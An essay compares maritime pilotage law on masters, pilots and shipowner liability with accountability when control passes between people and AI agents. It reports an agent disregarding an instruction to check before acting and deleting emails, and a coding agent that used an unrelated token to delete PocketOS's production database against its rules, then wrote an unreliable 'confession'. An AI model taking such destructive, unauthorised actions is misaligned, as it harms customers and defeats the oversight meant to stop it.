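# Who answers for an AI agent's error when control passes between human and agent

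## Masters, pilots and AI agents

A maritime pilot is a person with local knowledge who comes aboard to direct a ship through a difficult stretch of water, such as a harbour approach or a river. The ship's captain, known in law and at sea as the master, stays in command throughout. If the ship hits a pier while the pilot is directing it, it is not obvious which of them should answer for the damage. Courts and port authorities have been working on that question for centuries.

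People who use AI agents have started to run into a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. A person may hand it a task, take the task back partway through, and then hand it over again. If a file disappears during this process, it can be hard to say who was in charge at the time. Pilotage offers a long record of split control for comparison, though the two cases differ in some ways. A pilot is a professional who can lose their licence and who is aboard the same ship as everyone else, and some of what makes pilotage work may depend on that.

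### Who does what on a bridge

The bridge is the room from which a crew navigates. At sea, the officer of the watch is on duty there, monitoring the ship's position and nearby traffic, and a helmsman steers as ordered. The master commands the ship and represents its owner. In pilotage waters, the master and the pilot normally join the officer and helmsman to form the bridge team.

*Piloting Practices*, a chapter in a US study of navigation in port waters published by National Academies Press, defines a pilot as a mariner with expert knowledge of local waters and special skill in handling ships, who either directs the ship's movement or advises the master on it. Seafarers say that the pilot has the conduct of the ship, or "the conn", while the master keeps the command. According to *Master/Pilot Relationship* (1998), from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, the pilot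 sets course and speed, talks to the shore station that coordinates traffic, organises the tugs and advises on the mooring lines. Under the institute's guidance, the master and the officer of the watch keep their duties for the ship's safety while a pilot is aboard. They must keep checking the ship's position.

Ports want pilots aboard partly because a master may see a harbour once a year, or never before, and much of what matters there is not on the chart. The Hong Kong pilots' association gave a small example in a letter printed by the Nautical Institute. A master had complained that a pilot refused to come onto the open wing of the bridge, and hinted that the pilot, who had no raincoat, did not want to get wet. The association said the pilot needed to stay by the radio because small craft in those waters often announce their manoeuvres in Cantonese.

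A ship in trouble also endangers others, since one grounding can close a channel to everybody. The association wrote that Hong Kong makes pilotage compulsory because a pilot has a duty to the safety of all ships in the area. Under compulsory pilotage, the law requires a ship to take a pilot, and the shipowner does not choose which one.

The rest of that quarrel shows how easily the roles blur. By the pilot's account, the master reported that the anchor chain felt tight, and the pilot asked the second officer, who was at the engine control, for dead slow ahead to ease the strain. The master rebuked the pilot for bypassing him, and insisted that the pilot was there to assist and that the master could give any order on the ship. The association replied that a better understanding of the pilot's role would have helped to prevent the incident. Both men could have cited the institute's guidance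 to support their positions.

### From boarding to departure

On an inbound passage, the pilot takes a small boat to a boarding area on the seaward side of the entrance, climbs a ladder up the ship's side and goes to the bridge. There the master and pilot hold the master-pilot exchange, a briefing on the plan, the local conditions and how the ship handles. The official advice is to agree a full plan as soon as the pilot boards. That is feasible on departure, but the Nautical Institute points out that an arriving ship must often head in as soon as the pilot reaches the bridge, or it will run aground or get in another ship's way.

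The pilot then takes the conduct of the ship and gives the helm and engine orders, while the officers follow the ship's progress. One pilot may do the whole job, but at most ports on the US East Coast a bar pilot brings the ship in over the bar, the shallow bank at the entrance, and a docking master then brings it alongside the quay. A ship bound up the Mississippi to Baton Rouge may use three pilots in turn. A single arrival can therefore involve several handovers, some between people who share the bridge for only a few minutes. Once the ship is moored, the pilot leaves and conduct returns to the master. When the ship departs, the order reverses, and a boat collects the pilot beyond the entrance, sometimes taking them straight to the next incoming ship.

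### Agents, and the ways control moves

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Ordinary software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting an outside service. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or someone stops it. What the agent can do depends on its tools and on the passwords and keys it can access.

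The developer builds the AI model or the agent product, which may come from different companies. The deployer puts the agent to use. The supervisor oversees the agent as it works and can stop it or take over. In a small firm, one person may be both deployer and supervisor.

Control passes between supervisor and agent in roughly four ways:

- The person approves each step. The agent proposes a command and waits for a yes.
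- The person watches and interrupts. The agent proceeds unless somebody stops it, which is the nearest thing to a master standing beside a pilot.
- The agent calls the person in, when it meets something it lacks permission for or cannot resolve.
- The person comes back to finished work, and reviews what the agent has already done.

Real arrangements mix these. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that researchers have often ranked automation on a single scale, classically with ten levels, but that authority can also differ between gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. In their example, a personal assistant with access to a calendar might reasonably move a routine appointment unasked, but should wait for approval before cancelling an important meeting. They also doubt that approval alone solves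 much, because repeated requests wear people down and asking someone to decide achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise.

The mode can also change without the person noticing. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to check with her before acting on her email. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, this had worked on a dummy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting messages. Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. She had set up the first arrangement on the list but found herself in the second after the deletions had begun.

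### The PocketOS deletion

Car-rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, to manage reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them.

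The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give orders to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used that token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, a unit of storage. Railway's system complied at once, and the deletion took nine seconds. It erased the production database, the live data on which PocketOS's customers were running their businesses, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

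Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning customers arrived for cars at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. Railway then restored the data from its own backups. Cooper and Crane both told ABC News that this took about 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

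The agent's written instructions were stricter than its technical access. They prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. The wording that the agent later quoted covers commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally apply to a deletion request sent to a cloud provider, though such a request fell within the rule's purpose. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also authorised deleting volumes. Railway's interface for programs, unlike its dashboard for people, had no confirmation step or delay, so the written instructions were the only safeguard against the agent deleting the database.

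Crane blamed both vendors, writing that Cursor advertised guardrails that did not hold and that every Railway token was in effect a master key. He later conceded one error, in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." He compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver paid for but that turn out not to exist.

Railway accepted part of this. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path produced one with too much access. This contradicts Crane less than it seems to. The narrower tokens are limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token for staging alone would presumably have saved the database. Crane, however, thought his token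 was limited to one kind of operation, managing domains, and none of the narrower tokens is limited in that way. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the interface the agent used. Cooper's statement to ABC was blunter and blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

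When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it also produced a statement, which listed the rules it had broken and included the line "I violated every principle I was given". This statement is weak evidence of why the agent did what it did, though newspapers called it a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and Mirsky and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer. The log of commands is better evidence, but it shows only what happened, not why.

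It is also unclear which mode of control was in force. Crane's post does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. ICAEW describes him as monitoring the agent but unable to do anything. *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a forum post from ServiceNow, a software company that interviewed him, describes him as watching the deletion. If so, he was a supervisor with nine seconds to understand a request and stop it. He told ABC that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop."

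### Four meanings of "who answers"

Suppose a pilot orders a turn too late and the ship strikes a pier. "Who answers for it?" can then mean four things:

- Who had to act at the time? The officer of the watch, who could see the ship leaving its planned track, should have spoken up, and the master may have had to take over.
- Who is at fault, in the sense of having failed to take the care that the law or good practice requires? Perhaps the pilot, perhaps also an officer who had stopped checking the position.
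- Who pays? Often the shipowner, who was nowhere near. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can exist without any fault.
- Who faces discipline or punishment? A licensing authority may suspend the pilot, and a prosecutor may charge the master.

The answers can be four different parties, and arguments about AI agents often go wrong by switching from one to another. Crane's airbag comparison is about fault, and perhaps about payment, but it has no bearing on whether somebody at PocketOS should have been in a position to stop the agent. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" also switches between parties. It places the fault in a thing that can neither pay nor lose a licence, and the word "customer" then implicitly shifts the fault to PocketOS.

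Even who counts as a developer or a deployer is unsettled. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Anthropic as the developer and both Cursor and Crane as deployers, but Cursor's maker built the agent product and could equally count as a developer. The error first harmed the rental firms and the customers at their counters, who were outside this arrangement. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

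### What inquiry reports are for

Much of what outsiders know about ships' bridges comes from official accident inquiries, which address only some of the four questions. Under the casualty investigation code of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents, not to determine liability or apportion blame. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch follows that rule, and US law bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages. Keeping safety investigations separate from liability encourages witnesses to talk more freely and lets investigators name causes for which nobody is liable, such as a badly placed display or a habit of not questioning pilots.

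An inquiry may therefore find that a pilot's late turn caused a collision without deciding who must pay for the damage. A court may later divide the blame differently, on other evidence and for another purpose. Inquiry reports are good evidence of who knew what and who could have acted, but they don't reliably show who has to pay.

The public record on PocketOS is different because nearly all of it comes from Crane and Railway, who each have a reputation and possibly a lawsuit to think about. The Hong Kong pilots raised this problem about the master who reported their colleague, warning that people who publish such accounts risk becoming "witness, reporter, judge and vested interest, all at the same time". Crane and Railway agree on the token, the single request and the immediate deletion, so those facts are fairly safe. Their explanations of why it happened are more like arguments for their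 own side.

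## Command and conduct

In 1854, Britain's Merchant Shipping Act defined a pilot as "any person not belonging to a ship who has the conduct thereof". Canada copied the phrase into its first pilotage statute in 1873, and the Government of Canada's *Pilotage Act* (1985), as it stands in 2026, keeps it with slight changes, but Canada's legislators have never defined "conduct".

The Royal Commission on Pilotage (1968) tried to settle the meaning. The Canadian government appointed it after St Lawrence River pilots went on strike in 1962, and 336 people gave sworn evidence about how pilotage worked in practice.

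### An action and a power

The Commission gave "conduct" its ordinary meaning of having charge and control of the ship's movement. Unlike command, which is a power a person holds, conduct is something a person does. Identifying who had the conduct at a given moment therefore requires knowing what was happening on the bridge, because a licence or contract doesn't establish it.

Under the definition, an unlicensed stranger who gives the helm orders is the ship's pilot, but a licensed pilot whom the master consults and never puts in charge is not. The Commission took the same approach to who belongs to a ship. Canadian law generally barred unlicensed people from piloting in organised districts, so some ships added a "sailing master" to the crew list for the passage and removed the name at the end, and another ship then enrolled the same person. The Commission called this a subterfuge and wanted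 the law to disregard such an entry unless the person had stayed for the whole voyage or could prove that the engagement was genuine.

A master who hands conduct of the ship to a pilot keeps command of it. The Commission wrote that delegation "is not an abandonment of authority but merely one way of exercising authority", and it compared the pilot to a mate whom the master leaves in charge of navigation. The master still decides where the ship is going and when it leaves. The master must also warn the pilot of the ship's peculiarities, supervise the pilot's instructions and make sure that the crew carry them out. A master who entrusted the ship to a pilot "blindly" would be negligent. i-law's *Responsibility and Accountability in Maritime Law* separates the two roles because a ship can have only one master at a time, so even a compulsory pilot controls its navigation without commanding it.

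Witnesses told the Commission that masters normally gave pilots full charge of navigation and very rarely interfered. Some masters let the pilot bring the ship in and then berthed it themselves, so conduct of the ship can pass from one person to another during a single arrival.

### The dispute over advice

Many masters learn something different. A web guide, shipinspection.eu's *What is a pilot's legal status in relation to the master*, describes the pilot as an adviser with no control of navigation anywhere except the Panama Canal. It gives this as the reason ships enter "To Master's Orders and Pilot's Advice" in their records. The master in the Hong Kong quarrel held the same view and, according to the pilot's report in the Nautical Institute letter, repeatedly called it company policy.

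George Quick calls the adviser view a myth, at least in North America. He was for many years a vice president of the pilots' group in the International Organization of Masters, Mates & Pilots, a seafarers' union. In *The Role of the Pilot in Risk Management*, he relies partly on the Commission's argument about time. The Commission cited a supertanker entering the Courtenay Bay channel at Saint John and a large ship coming down through the railway bridge at New Westminster, where a pilot who had to persuade the master of each turn would put the ship aground. It also quoted J. T. Behan, a marine insurer, who had said of the St Lawrence that "the first course a ship is committed to is frequently the last."

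Quick's other practical argument is that if the master could accept or reject the pilot's judgement at will, the pilot might go along with a passage that seemed unsafe, believing that the master would take the blame. Quick writes that no American decision has ever held compulsory pilotage to be advisory, and cites an 1894 Supreme Court ruling that "the whole conduct of the navigation" belongs temporarily to the pilot. He thinks the log entry about advice may well confuse the people on the bridge before an accident, though it does not mislead American courts afterwards.

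German law starts from the opposite position. The country's pilotage statute, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz über das Seelotswesen* (1954), defines a sea pilot as a *Berater*, an adviser with knowledge of local waters. The pilot must advise the master and may do so from another ship or from the shore. According to lecture notes on maritime law from Universität Hamburg (2014), this definition means that the pilot only advises and does not take over the conduct of the ship. A government bill of June 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Seelotsgesetzes* (2026), would change how Germany selects pilots and pays for their training but keep the word "adviser".

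German pilots do not seem to think this makes them less independent. Their national chamber, the Bundeslotsenkammer (2020), describes its members as independent advisers to the master, bound only by the safety and smooth flow of traffic. This weakens Quick's argument about incentives, because someone who holds a public licence may be able to speak freely whether the law calls their words orders or advice. It does not weaken the argument about time, since an independent adviser still needs somebody to listen and decide.

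On the bridge, the two traditions are closer than their statutes suggest. The German statute keeps the master responsible even when the master lets the pilot give independent orders, a provision that would be pointless if German pilots only advised. The Commission found similar mixtures of advice and command in the 1960s. In Denmark, a pilot had no right to command the crew but was not responsible if the person in command did not carry out the pilot's demands fast enough. In Sweden, the pilot gave instructions directly to the helmsman unless the master objected. *Pilotage & Master-Pilot Relationship*, a guide for masters and pilots, describes providing accurate information as the pilot's primary duty but notes that in practice the pilot will often have the conn on the master's behalf.

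The Commission concluded that the way legislation covers this is a question of semantics. That probably goes too far. Although the label cannot show who was directing the ship, it shapes what a master and a pilot expect of each other, and in Hong Kong the two men quarrelled over those expectations.

Panama gives its pilots the most control. Under the Panama Canal Authority's *Agreement No. 360* (2019), the canal pilot controls the ship's navigation and movement, while the crew is responsible for passing on and executing the pilot's orders correctly and on time. The Commission had treated the canal as a place where the law takes even command of navigation away from the master during the trip. It noted that the canal's operator at the time supplied its own helmsmen and line handlers and accepted a duty to pay for damage in the locks.

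### Power and authority

Quick explains the relationship with a distinction of his own. Power is the ability to act, whether or not one has the right. Authority is the right to act, whether or not one has the means. (The Commission used "power" for the master's legal standing, which in Quick's vocabulary would be closer to authority.)

At sea, the master has both the authority to direct the ship's movement and the power to do so, because the crew obeys the master. Quick argues that when the ship enters compulsory pilotage waters, the authority passes by law to the pilot, while the master keeps the power. They then need each other, since the pilot relies on the master's crew to turn the ship and the master cannot lawfully move it without the pilot. Quick regards this as a safety device because both have to find the passage acceptable before the ship moves.

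Quick cites the Commission in support, but they disagree about where the pilot's authority comes from. The Commission holds that it comes from the master, who can withdraw it "at will", while Quick holds that it comes from the state and that the master can't take it back just because they would have steered differently. Canada has since taken a position between the two. Its *Pilotage Act* makes the pilot responsible to the master for safe navigation, but the master needs reasonable grounds to take back the conduct of the ship and must explain the decision to the minister in writing within three days.

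Quick was also writing as a pilots' representative, during an argument with Intertanko, the tanker owners' association, over how pilotage should work. His account favours the pilots where the law is unsettled. The distinction between power and authority is useful even without that part of his case, and it matters more for AI agents than for ships.

### A test for who has the conduct

The order "Port ten" and the advice "I would come to port about now" can carry the same information. The helmsman turns the wheel on hearing the order, whereas the master considers the advice and decides whether to give an order. This suggests that whoever gives orders that take effect without further deliberation has the conduct, whatever the log records. The test is an inference from the Commission's reasoning, and no statute discussed here contains it in these words.

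For this test, deliberation means that somebody considers whether the order is right, with enough information and time to refuse it. A helmsman who repeats an order and carries it out has not deliberated. The master's standing ability to countermand an order doesn't count as deliberation either, since otherwise no pilot would ever have the conduct of a ship. Choosing the destination, which the master does on every voyage, also doesn't count.

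The best evidence of conduct is a record of the orders themselves, which is far more informative than a stock phrase about the pilot's advice. The Panama Canal Authority requires ships over 76 metres long to log every engine order twice, on the bridge when it is sent and in the engine room when it arrives, and to hand over both books after an accident.

With software, an order is any command that changes something, such as a file, an account or a payment. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to free up disk space, reads the command it suggests and decides to type it in. The person has the conduct, and the chatbot is an adviser in the German statute's sense. If the person pastes the command without reading it, nobody has deliberated, and this no longer holds for that command.

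When an agent rewrites part of a program and submits the change for approval, a reviewer who reads the change and could reject it has the conduct of the live system. The agent still has the conduct of its own working copy, where it has been editing files and running tests without asking anyone. Who has the conduct depends on the part of the job, as it did with the masters who did their own berthing.

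The log is most misleading when someone approves every step an agent takes without reading it. The log shows a human approval beside each command, but by the test, the agent has the conduct. The approver is there to think about the orders but is only carrying them out, as a helmsman would. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear people down, which suggests that this will be common. Most people presumably read some requests and approve others unread, so the conduct may pass back and forth many times in an hour without anyone noticing. The timing of approvals would help an investigator work out who had the conduct at each step. If someone approved a forty-line script half a second after it appeared, they had not read it.

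Even if the agent had the conduct, meaning that it was steering, the approver is not excused. In the Commission's view, letting someone else steer while paying no attention is itself negligent.

The case of an agent running overnight is simpler. The agent has the conduct from the moment the supervisor leaves until somebody looks again. The supervisor keeps the command, because they set the task and can cut off the agent's access, but they are asleep. The agent is then like a pilot alone on the bridge, which never happens on a properly run ship. The Commission insisted that the pilot is not the officer of the watch and never should be, so the master or one of the ship's officers has to be there supervising.

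The test also applies to PocketOS. Even if Crane was watching, nobody considered the deletion before it took effect, so the agent had the conduct of the company's live data, although nobody had intended this.

### The argument for the comparison

The case for treating an agent as a kind of pilot has four premises: the agent has expertise that the supervisor lacks, it works too fast for the two to confer over each step, it has the conduct only for the length of a task, and the supervisor keeps the command throughout. If all four hold, much of what a master is expected to do under the law and practice of pilotage, such as briefing the pilot and watching the ship's progress, ought to carry over to supervisors.

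The premise about expertise is partly true, since people do use agents for work they could not do themselves, such as writing in a programming language they have never learned. But a pilot adds local knowledge to the master's general expertise, and with agents it tends to be the other way round. The underlying model has learned a great deal about databases in general, while the people at the company know, or are better placed to find out, which database is live and what each password opens. The supervisor therefore has more to tell the agent than a master has to tell a pilot, and often has better grounds to object.

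An agent may lack expertise even when people trust it. The Commission was disturbed to find that pilots in Prince Edward Island were not qualified mariners. The local authority had asked the pilots to warn masters of their limited qualifications, but the masters still let them navigate and berth the ships.

Agents can issue commands faster than anyone can read them. But unlike a ship, which cannot hold still in a narrow channel while two people talk, most software can wait. Stopping for an answer usually causes the deployer only some delay and inconvenience, which is why Railway could start delaying deletions. There are exceptions, such as an agent defending a network during an attack, but in ordinary office work the necessity that justifies giving a pilot the conduct is mostly missing. Because the deployer has chosen speed, it is harder for them to plead afterwards that there was no time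 to check.

A pilot's conduct of a ship is temporary and has definite limits. The Panama regulation, for example, names the beacon and buoys that mark where pilots board and leave. An agent's task has a boundary only if somebody has set one, and its passwords may keep working long after the job is done. Under the Canadian law that the Commission studied, a licensed pilot who took a ship beyond the limits of the district was still its pilot but counted as unlicensed, which was a sensible rule. The agent at PocketOS crossed a similar boundary when it went from the test system to the live data, where it had the conduct without permission.

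The premise about retained command is the weakest, as Quick's distinction shows. A pilot has authority but needs the crew to carry out orders, while an agent with the right password can send commands straight to the machine. At PocketOS, the agent had the power to delete the database but no authority to do so. On a ship, the work itself requires two parties to cooperate before anything moves. With an agent, somebody has to build that separation deliberately, by limiting what a password allows or by making certain commands wait for a person's approval. Otherwise, the supervisor keeps command only if they can cut off access in time.

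The other half of the old definition is that a pilot does not belong to the ship. An outside company usually builds the agent's model and can change it, which makes the agent an outsider like a pilot. But the agent may also follow the deployer's instructions every day for months, as a crew member would. The Commission's comparison with a mate may fit that arrangement better, and it fits better still when the same firm builds and runs the agent.

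### Objections

Critics of the comparison can point out that a pilot has several things an agent lacks, most obviously a licence. In Canada's compulsory pilotage areas, nobody may have the conduct of a ship without a licence or a pilotage certificate, unless the master has taken over or another exception applies, and the minister can suspend or cancel either document. When a company gives an agent access to a database, it is usually an agent that no public examiner has tested.

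But a pilot's conduct of a ship never depended on a licence. In 1968, parts of Canada's coast had no licensing system, and unreliable pilots could compete for work from masters who had little chance to choose carefully. The Commission thought these masters had to take care before handing over their ships. AI agents seem much like pilots in those waters, so the comparison still holds despite the objection, but more of the burden of choosing well falls on the deployer.

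A more fundamental difference is that a pilot answers to a public authority and is independent of the shipowner. Quick quotes a review for the Florida Senate in which Judge John Upchurch warned that pilots who had to compete for work would be likely to compromise on safety to please owners. He also cites a 1978 survey on the pressures that masters face, reported by William Gray of Exxon, in which 40 per cent of those who answered said companies graded captains mainly on keeping to schedule. Compulsory pilotage is meant to shield the pilot from such pressure. In 1997 the American Pilots' Association even declared that a compulsory pilot is not a member of the bridge team, because of the pilot's duties to the public.

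An AI agent has little of a pilot's independence. The deployer selects it, writes its instructions and can easily replace it with a competitor's product. Developers build in some refusals that the deployer cannot switch off, which gives the agent a degree of independence, but the developer is also selling the agent to the deployer. A pilot does not need to be independent to have the conduct of a ship; the Commission mentions two brothers who piloted ships as employees of Canada Steamship Lines. But when an independent pilot agrees to take a ship in, the master has some evidence that it is safe, because the pilot could have refused without losing the owner's custom. A supervisor learns much less about whether an instruction was safe from the fact that an agent carried it out.

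The objection about punishment matters most in deciding who answers. A pilot can lose a livelihood, and is aboard if the ship sinks. Canadian law made it an offence for a pilot to endanger a ship through misconduct. In Germany, the authorities must revoke a pilot's licence if repeated or gross breaches of duty show that the pilot is unfit for the work, and they can order further training, at the pilot's own expense, after repeated lapses of care. A developer can similarly alter a model after an error, but nothing obvious in AI corresponds to the loss of a livelihood. A court or an authority that finds a pilot had the conduct has therefore identified a person who may have to answer. If it finds that an agent had the conduct, it still has to look for that person among the supervisor, the deployer and the developer.

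Lastly, a pilot steers one ship at a time, so a misjudged current affects only that ship. The same model may be running in thousands of companies, and a tendency that causes a bad deletion at one can cause the same at others that afternoon. A person overseeing a dozen agents also has all of them giving orders at once, and cannot supervise each as closely as the Commission's witnesses said masters supervised a pilot. By contrast, where several pilots work on one ship, German law requires that only one of them advise the master, who must know beforehand which one it is.

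The scale does make faults easier to correct, since a developer that finds one can often fix every copy within days, whereas a pilotage authority has to retrain its pilots one by one. But the developer can therefore also change how every copy behaves while the agents are at work, without being present for any of the jobs. No one in pilotage has that kind of control, so neither the master's role nor the pilot's is a good guide to what a developer owes.

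## Who pays when a pilot errs

In Britain today, the shipowner normally pays for the damage when a compulsory pilot errs, even though the owner may not hear of the accident until the next day. For most of the nineteenth century, the owner was not liable under English law. Lawmakers changed this mainly because of its effect on the people whose property the ships had hit.

### The old defence

Employers generally pay for harm their employees do at work. English judges justified this by saying that the employer chooses the employee and gives the orders. Neither reason fits a compulsory pilot. In 1815 the English judge Lord Ellenborough asked whether the ship's master appoints the pilot and answered "Certainly not". The pilot therefore did not represent the master or the owner, and the owner did not have to pay.

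The UK Parliament had put the same exemption into a statute in 1812 and kept it in later ones. Under section 633 of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1894*, a ship's owner or master was not "answerable to any person whatever" for damage that a qualified pilot caused while in charge of the ship in a district where pilotage was compulsory.

Some judges disliked the rule. In 1814 Sir William Scott held that the injured party could claim against the ship, and that the owners could then recover what they could from the pilot. A later judge, Stephen Lushington, set that decision aside because he thought Scott had been entirely unaware of the statute. But the courts kept the exemption narrow. The owner had to prove that the pilot was actually in charge and solely at fault, and lost the defence if the crew had contributed to the accident in any degree.

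Owners therefore had every reason to argue that an accident was the pilot's fault alone. Woonings's *The Plot of the Pilot* (2010) describes an almost endless run of British court cases in which owners tried to do this.

### What the injured party got

The pilot was still liable, but not for much. Under section 620 of the same Act, a pilot appointed by Trinity House, which licensed pilots for London and many other ports, owed no more than the amount of a bond plus the fee for the voyage. The bond was £100, as the MP Norman Craig noted in a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1912). If a steamer under a compulsory pilot sank a Thames barge, the barge's owner could get nothing from the steamer's owner and little more than £100 from the pilot. If the barge was to blame, its owner had to pay for the damage to the steamer.

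Craig also alleged that owners were arranging to get the immunity. He said that some London owners registered their ships at other ports so that pilotage in London would be compulsory for them, and that masters in the coasting trade deliberately went without the certificates that would have let them pilot their own ships on the Thames. Sydney Buxton, the minister responsible, replied that an official committee had confirmed some of what Craig described, but he did not say which parts. If Craig was right, these owners wanted a pilot aboard for the legal protection, whether or not they needed help with navigation.

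Two committees in the 1870s proposed abolishing compulsory pilotage to remedy the unfairness. Two later committees, in 1888 and 1911, proposed keeping it but ending the owners' immunity. The 1911 committee found it "difficult to exaggerate the hardships" of people whose property had been damaged.

### The ship as the wrongdoer

American courts had already ruled differently. On 15 July 1863 the British steamship China was leaving New York for Liverpool with a licensed pilot in charge. Just outside Sandy Hook, at the entrance to the port, it struck and sank the brig Kentucky. The crew had obeyed the pilot's orders, and nobody disputed that the pilot was grossly at fault. New York law required foreign ships to take a pilot, and the first pilot to offer had a right to the job.

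In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court agreed with the steamship's owners that they had been compelled to take the pilot. The master could have refused him and paid the fee anyway, but the Court considered that no more a free choice than breaking a law and paying the fine. The owners still lost, because the claim was against the ship. Under maritime law, a collision gives the injured party a lien on the ship at fault. This claim stays attached to the ship even if the owner sells it, and a court can enforce it by seizing the ship. The law treats the ship as the wrongdoer, so it does not matter whether the pilot was the owner's servant.

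Justice Noah Swayne, who wrote the opinion, added some practical reasons. A remedy against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", since few pilots could pay a large claim, and it would fail most often where the damage was greatest. The pilot's work benefited the ship and cargo as much as the crew's did, and both were paid from the same source. Swayne also argued that the owners had sent their ship to New York voluntarily and were bound to know the local law. That argument is circular, because the Court was still deciding what the law was.

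Swayne also argued that the master could remove the pilot as freely as any subordinate officer, so the difference between the two was mostly one of form. Quick's reading of later American law rules that out. The lien depends instead on the ship being valuable and on a court being able to seize it, neither of which is obviously true of an AI agent.

### A pier in New York

The lien did not help the owner of a New York pier. On 10 December 1892, the French steamer La Bretagne struck the pier while leaving for Le Havre and did a little over $13,000 of damage. Again, the ship had been required to take a pilot, and the pilot alone was at fault. At that time American admiralty courts, which apply maritime law, did not hear claims for damage on land, so the pier's owner had to sue the steamship company in an ordinary common-law action, where no lien was available.

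The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). Justice Horace Gray followed Lord Ellenborough and the other English judges and held that the shipowner did not have to pay. New York's rules let an owner object to a particular pilot, but the port's pilot commissioners then picked the replacement, so Gray did not think the owner had chosen the pilot.

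Gray left *The China* in force. Both pilots had made the same sort of mistake, but the brig was afloat and the pier was not. The brig's owners could therefore recover from the ship, while the pier's owner had only a claim against the pilot. Under the two decisions, a claimant with a lien could take the ship, but if it was worth less than the damage, the claimant probably could not reach the owner's other assets.

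Congress closed most of the gap in 1948 by extending admiralty jurisdiction to damage that ships do on land. In the Ninth Circuit's *The Italian Motorship Ilice* (1976), California's transport department brought a single admiralty action against a ship, its owner, its compulsory pilot and its master.

### Brussels and Westminster

Leslie Scott, a barrister and MP who helped negotiate a treaty on collisions at Brussels in 1910, estimated that Britain was by then one of only two or three countries that still had the old defence. Article 5 of the treaty, officially published in HM Stationery Office's *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913), makes a ship liable for a collision caused by its pilot's fault, even if the pilot was "carried by compulsion of law". The treaty covers damage to other vessels and to the people and goods aboard them, so it would not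 have helped the owner of a pier.

An additional article let states postpone Article 5 until they had agreed on limits to shipowners' liability. British owners had asked for this. Scott explained that they were willing to give up the defence but wanted foreign governments to accept a common limit on damages in exchange.

In February 1913, before the negotiations had finished, Sir Edwin Cornwall proposed a clause in Parliament that would end the defence within five years whatever their outcome. The debate in Hansard (1913) contains most of the arguments people still have about the rule. Mr Holt, who opposed the clause, said that harbours imposed pilots to protect the harbour and the other craft in it, and that shipowners were content with voluntary pilots and would pay for the damage those pilots did. He argued that a shipowner with a compulsory pilot was as innocent as the person whose barge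 the pilot had sunk. Watson Rutherford predicted that masters would stop obeying pilots once they had to answer for the results, which would make compulsory pilotage pointless.

Scott thought the existing law had the worse effect on masters. If the pilot made a mistake and the master did not interfere, the owner paid nothing, so the master lost some of the sense of responsibility that Scott considered the best safeguard a ship has. He said the chairman of Cunard, the passenger line, agreed.

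The clause became section 15 of the UK Parliament's *Pilotage Act, 1913*. It made the owner or master answerable "in the same manner as he would if pilotage were not compulsory", from 1 January 1918 at the latest. Until then, section 14 prevented the old defence from being used in any area where pilotage newly became compulsory. Rutherford's prediction was wrong in at least one respect, because Britain still has compulsory pilotage.

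Parliament kept the limit on what a pilot could owe. Pilots appointed by Trinity House already had this limit under the Act of 1894, though Quick credits it to the 1913 Act. Section 35 of the 1913 Act gave it to any licensed pilot who had provided a bond under the local by-laws, and a late amendment, recorded in Hansard, capped the bond at £100.

The present law is the UK's *Pilotage Act 1987*. Under section 16, a shipowner or master has the same liability when pilotage is compulsory as when the pilot is taken by choice. The section creates no new liability, so the injured party still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as negligent navigation. Section 22 limits the pilot's liability to £1,000 plus the pilotage charges for the voyage, however many people have suffered losses. A harbour authority that employs pilots owes at most £1,000 for each pilot on its staff, unless the authority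 itself is guilty of something close to deliberate wrongdoing.

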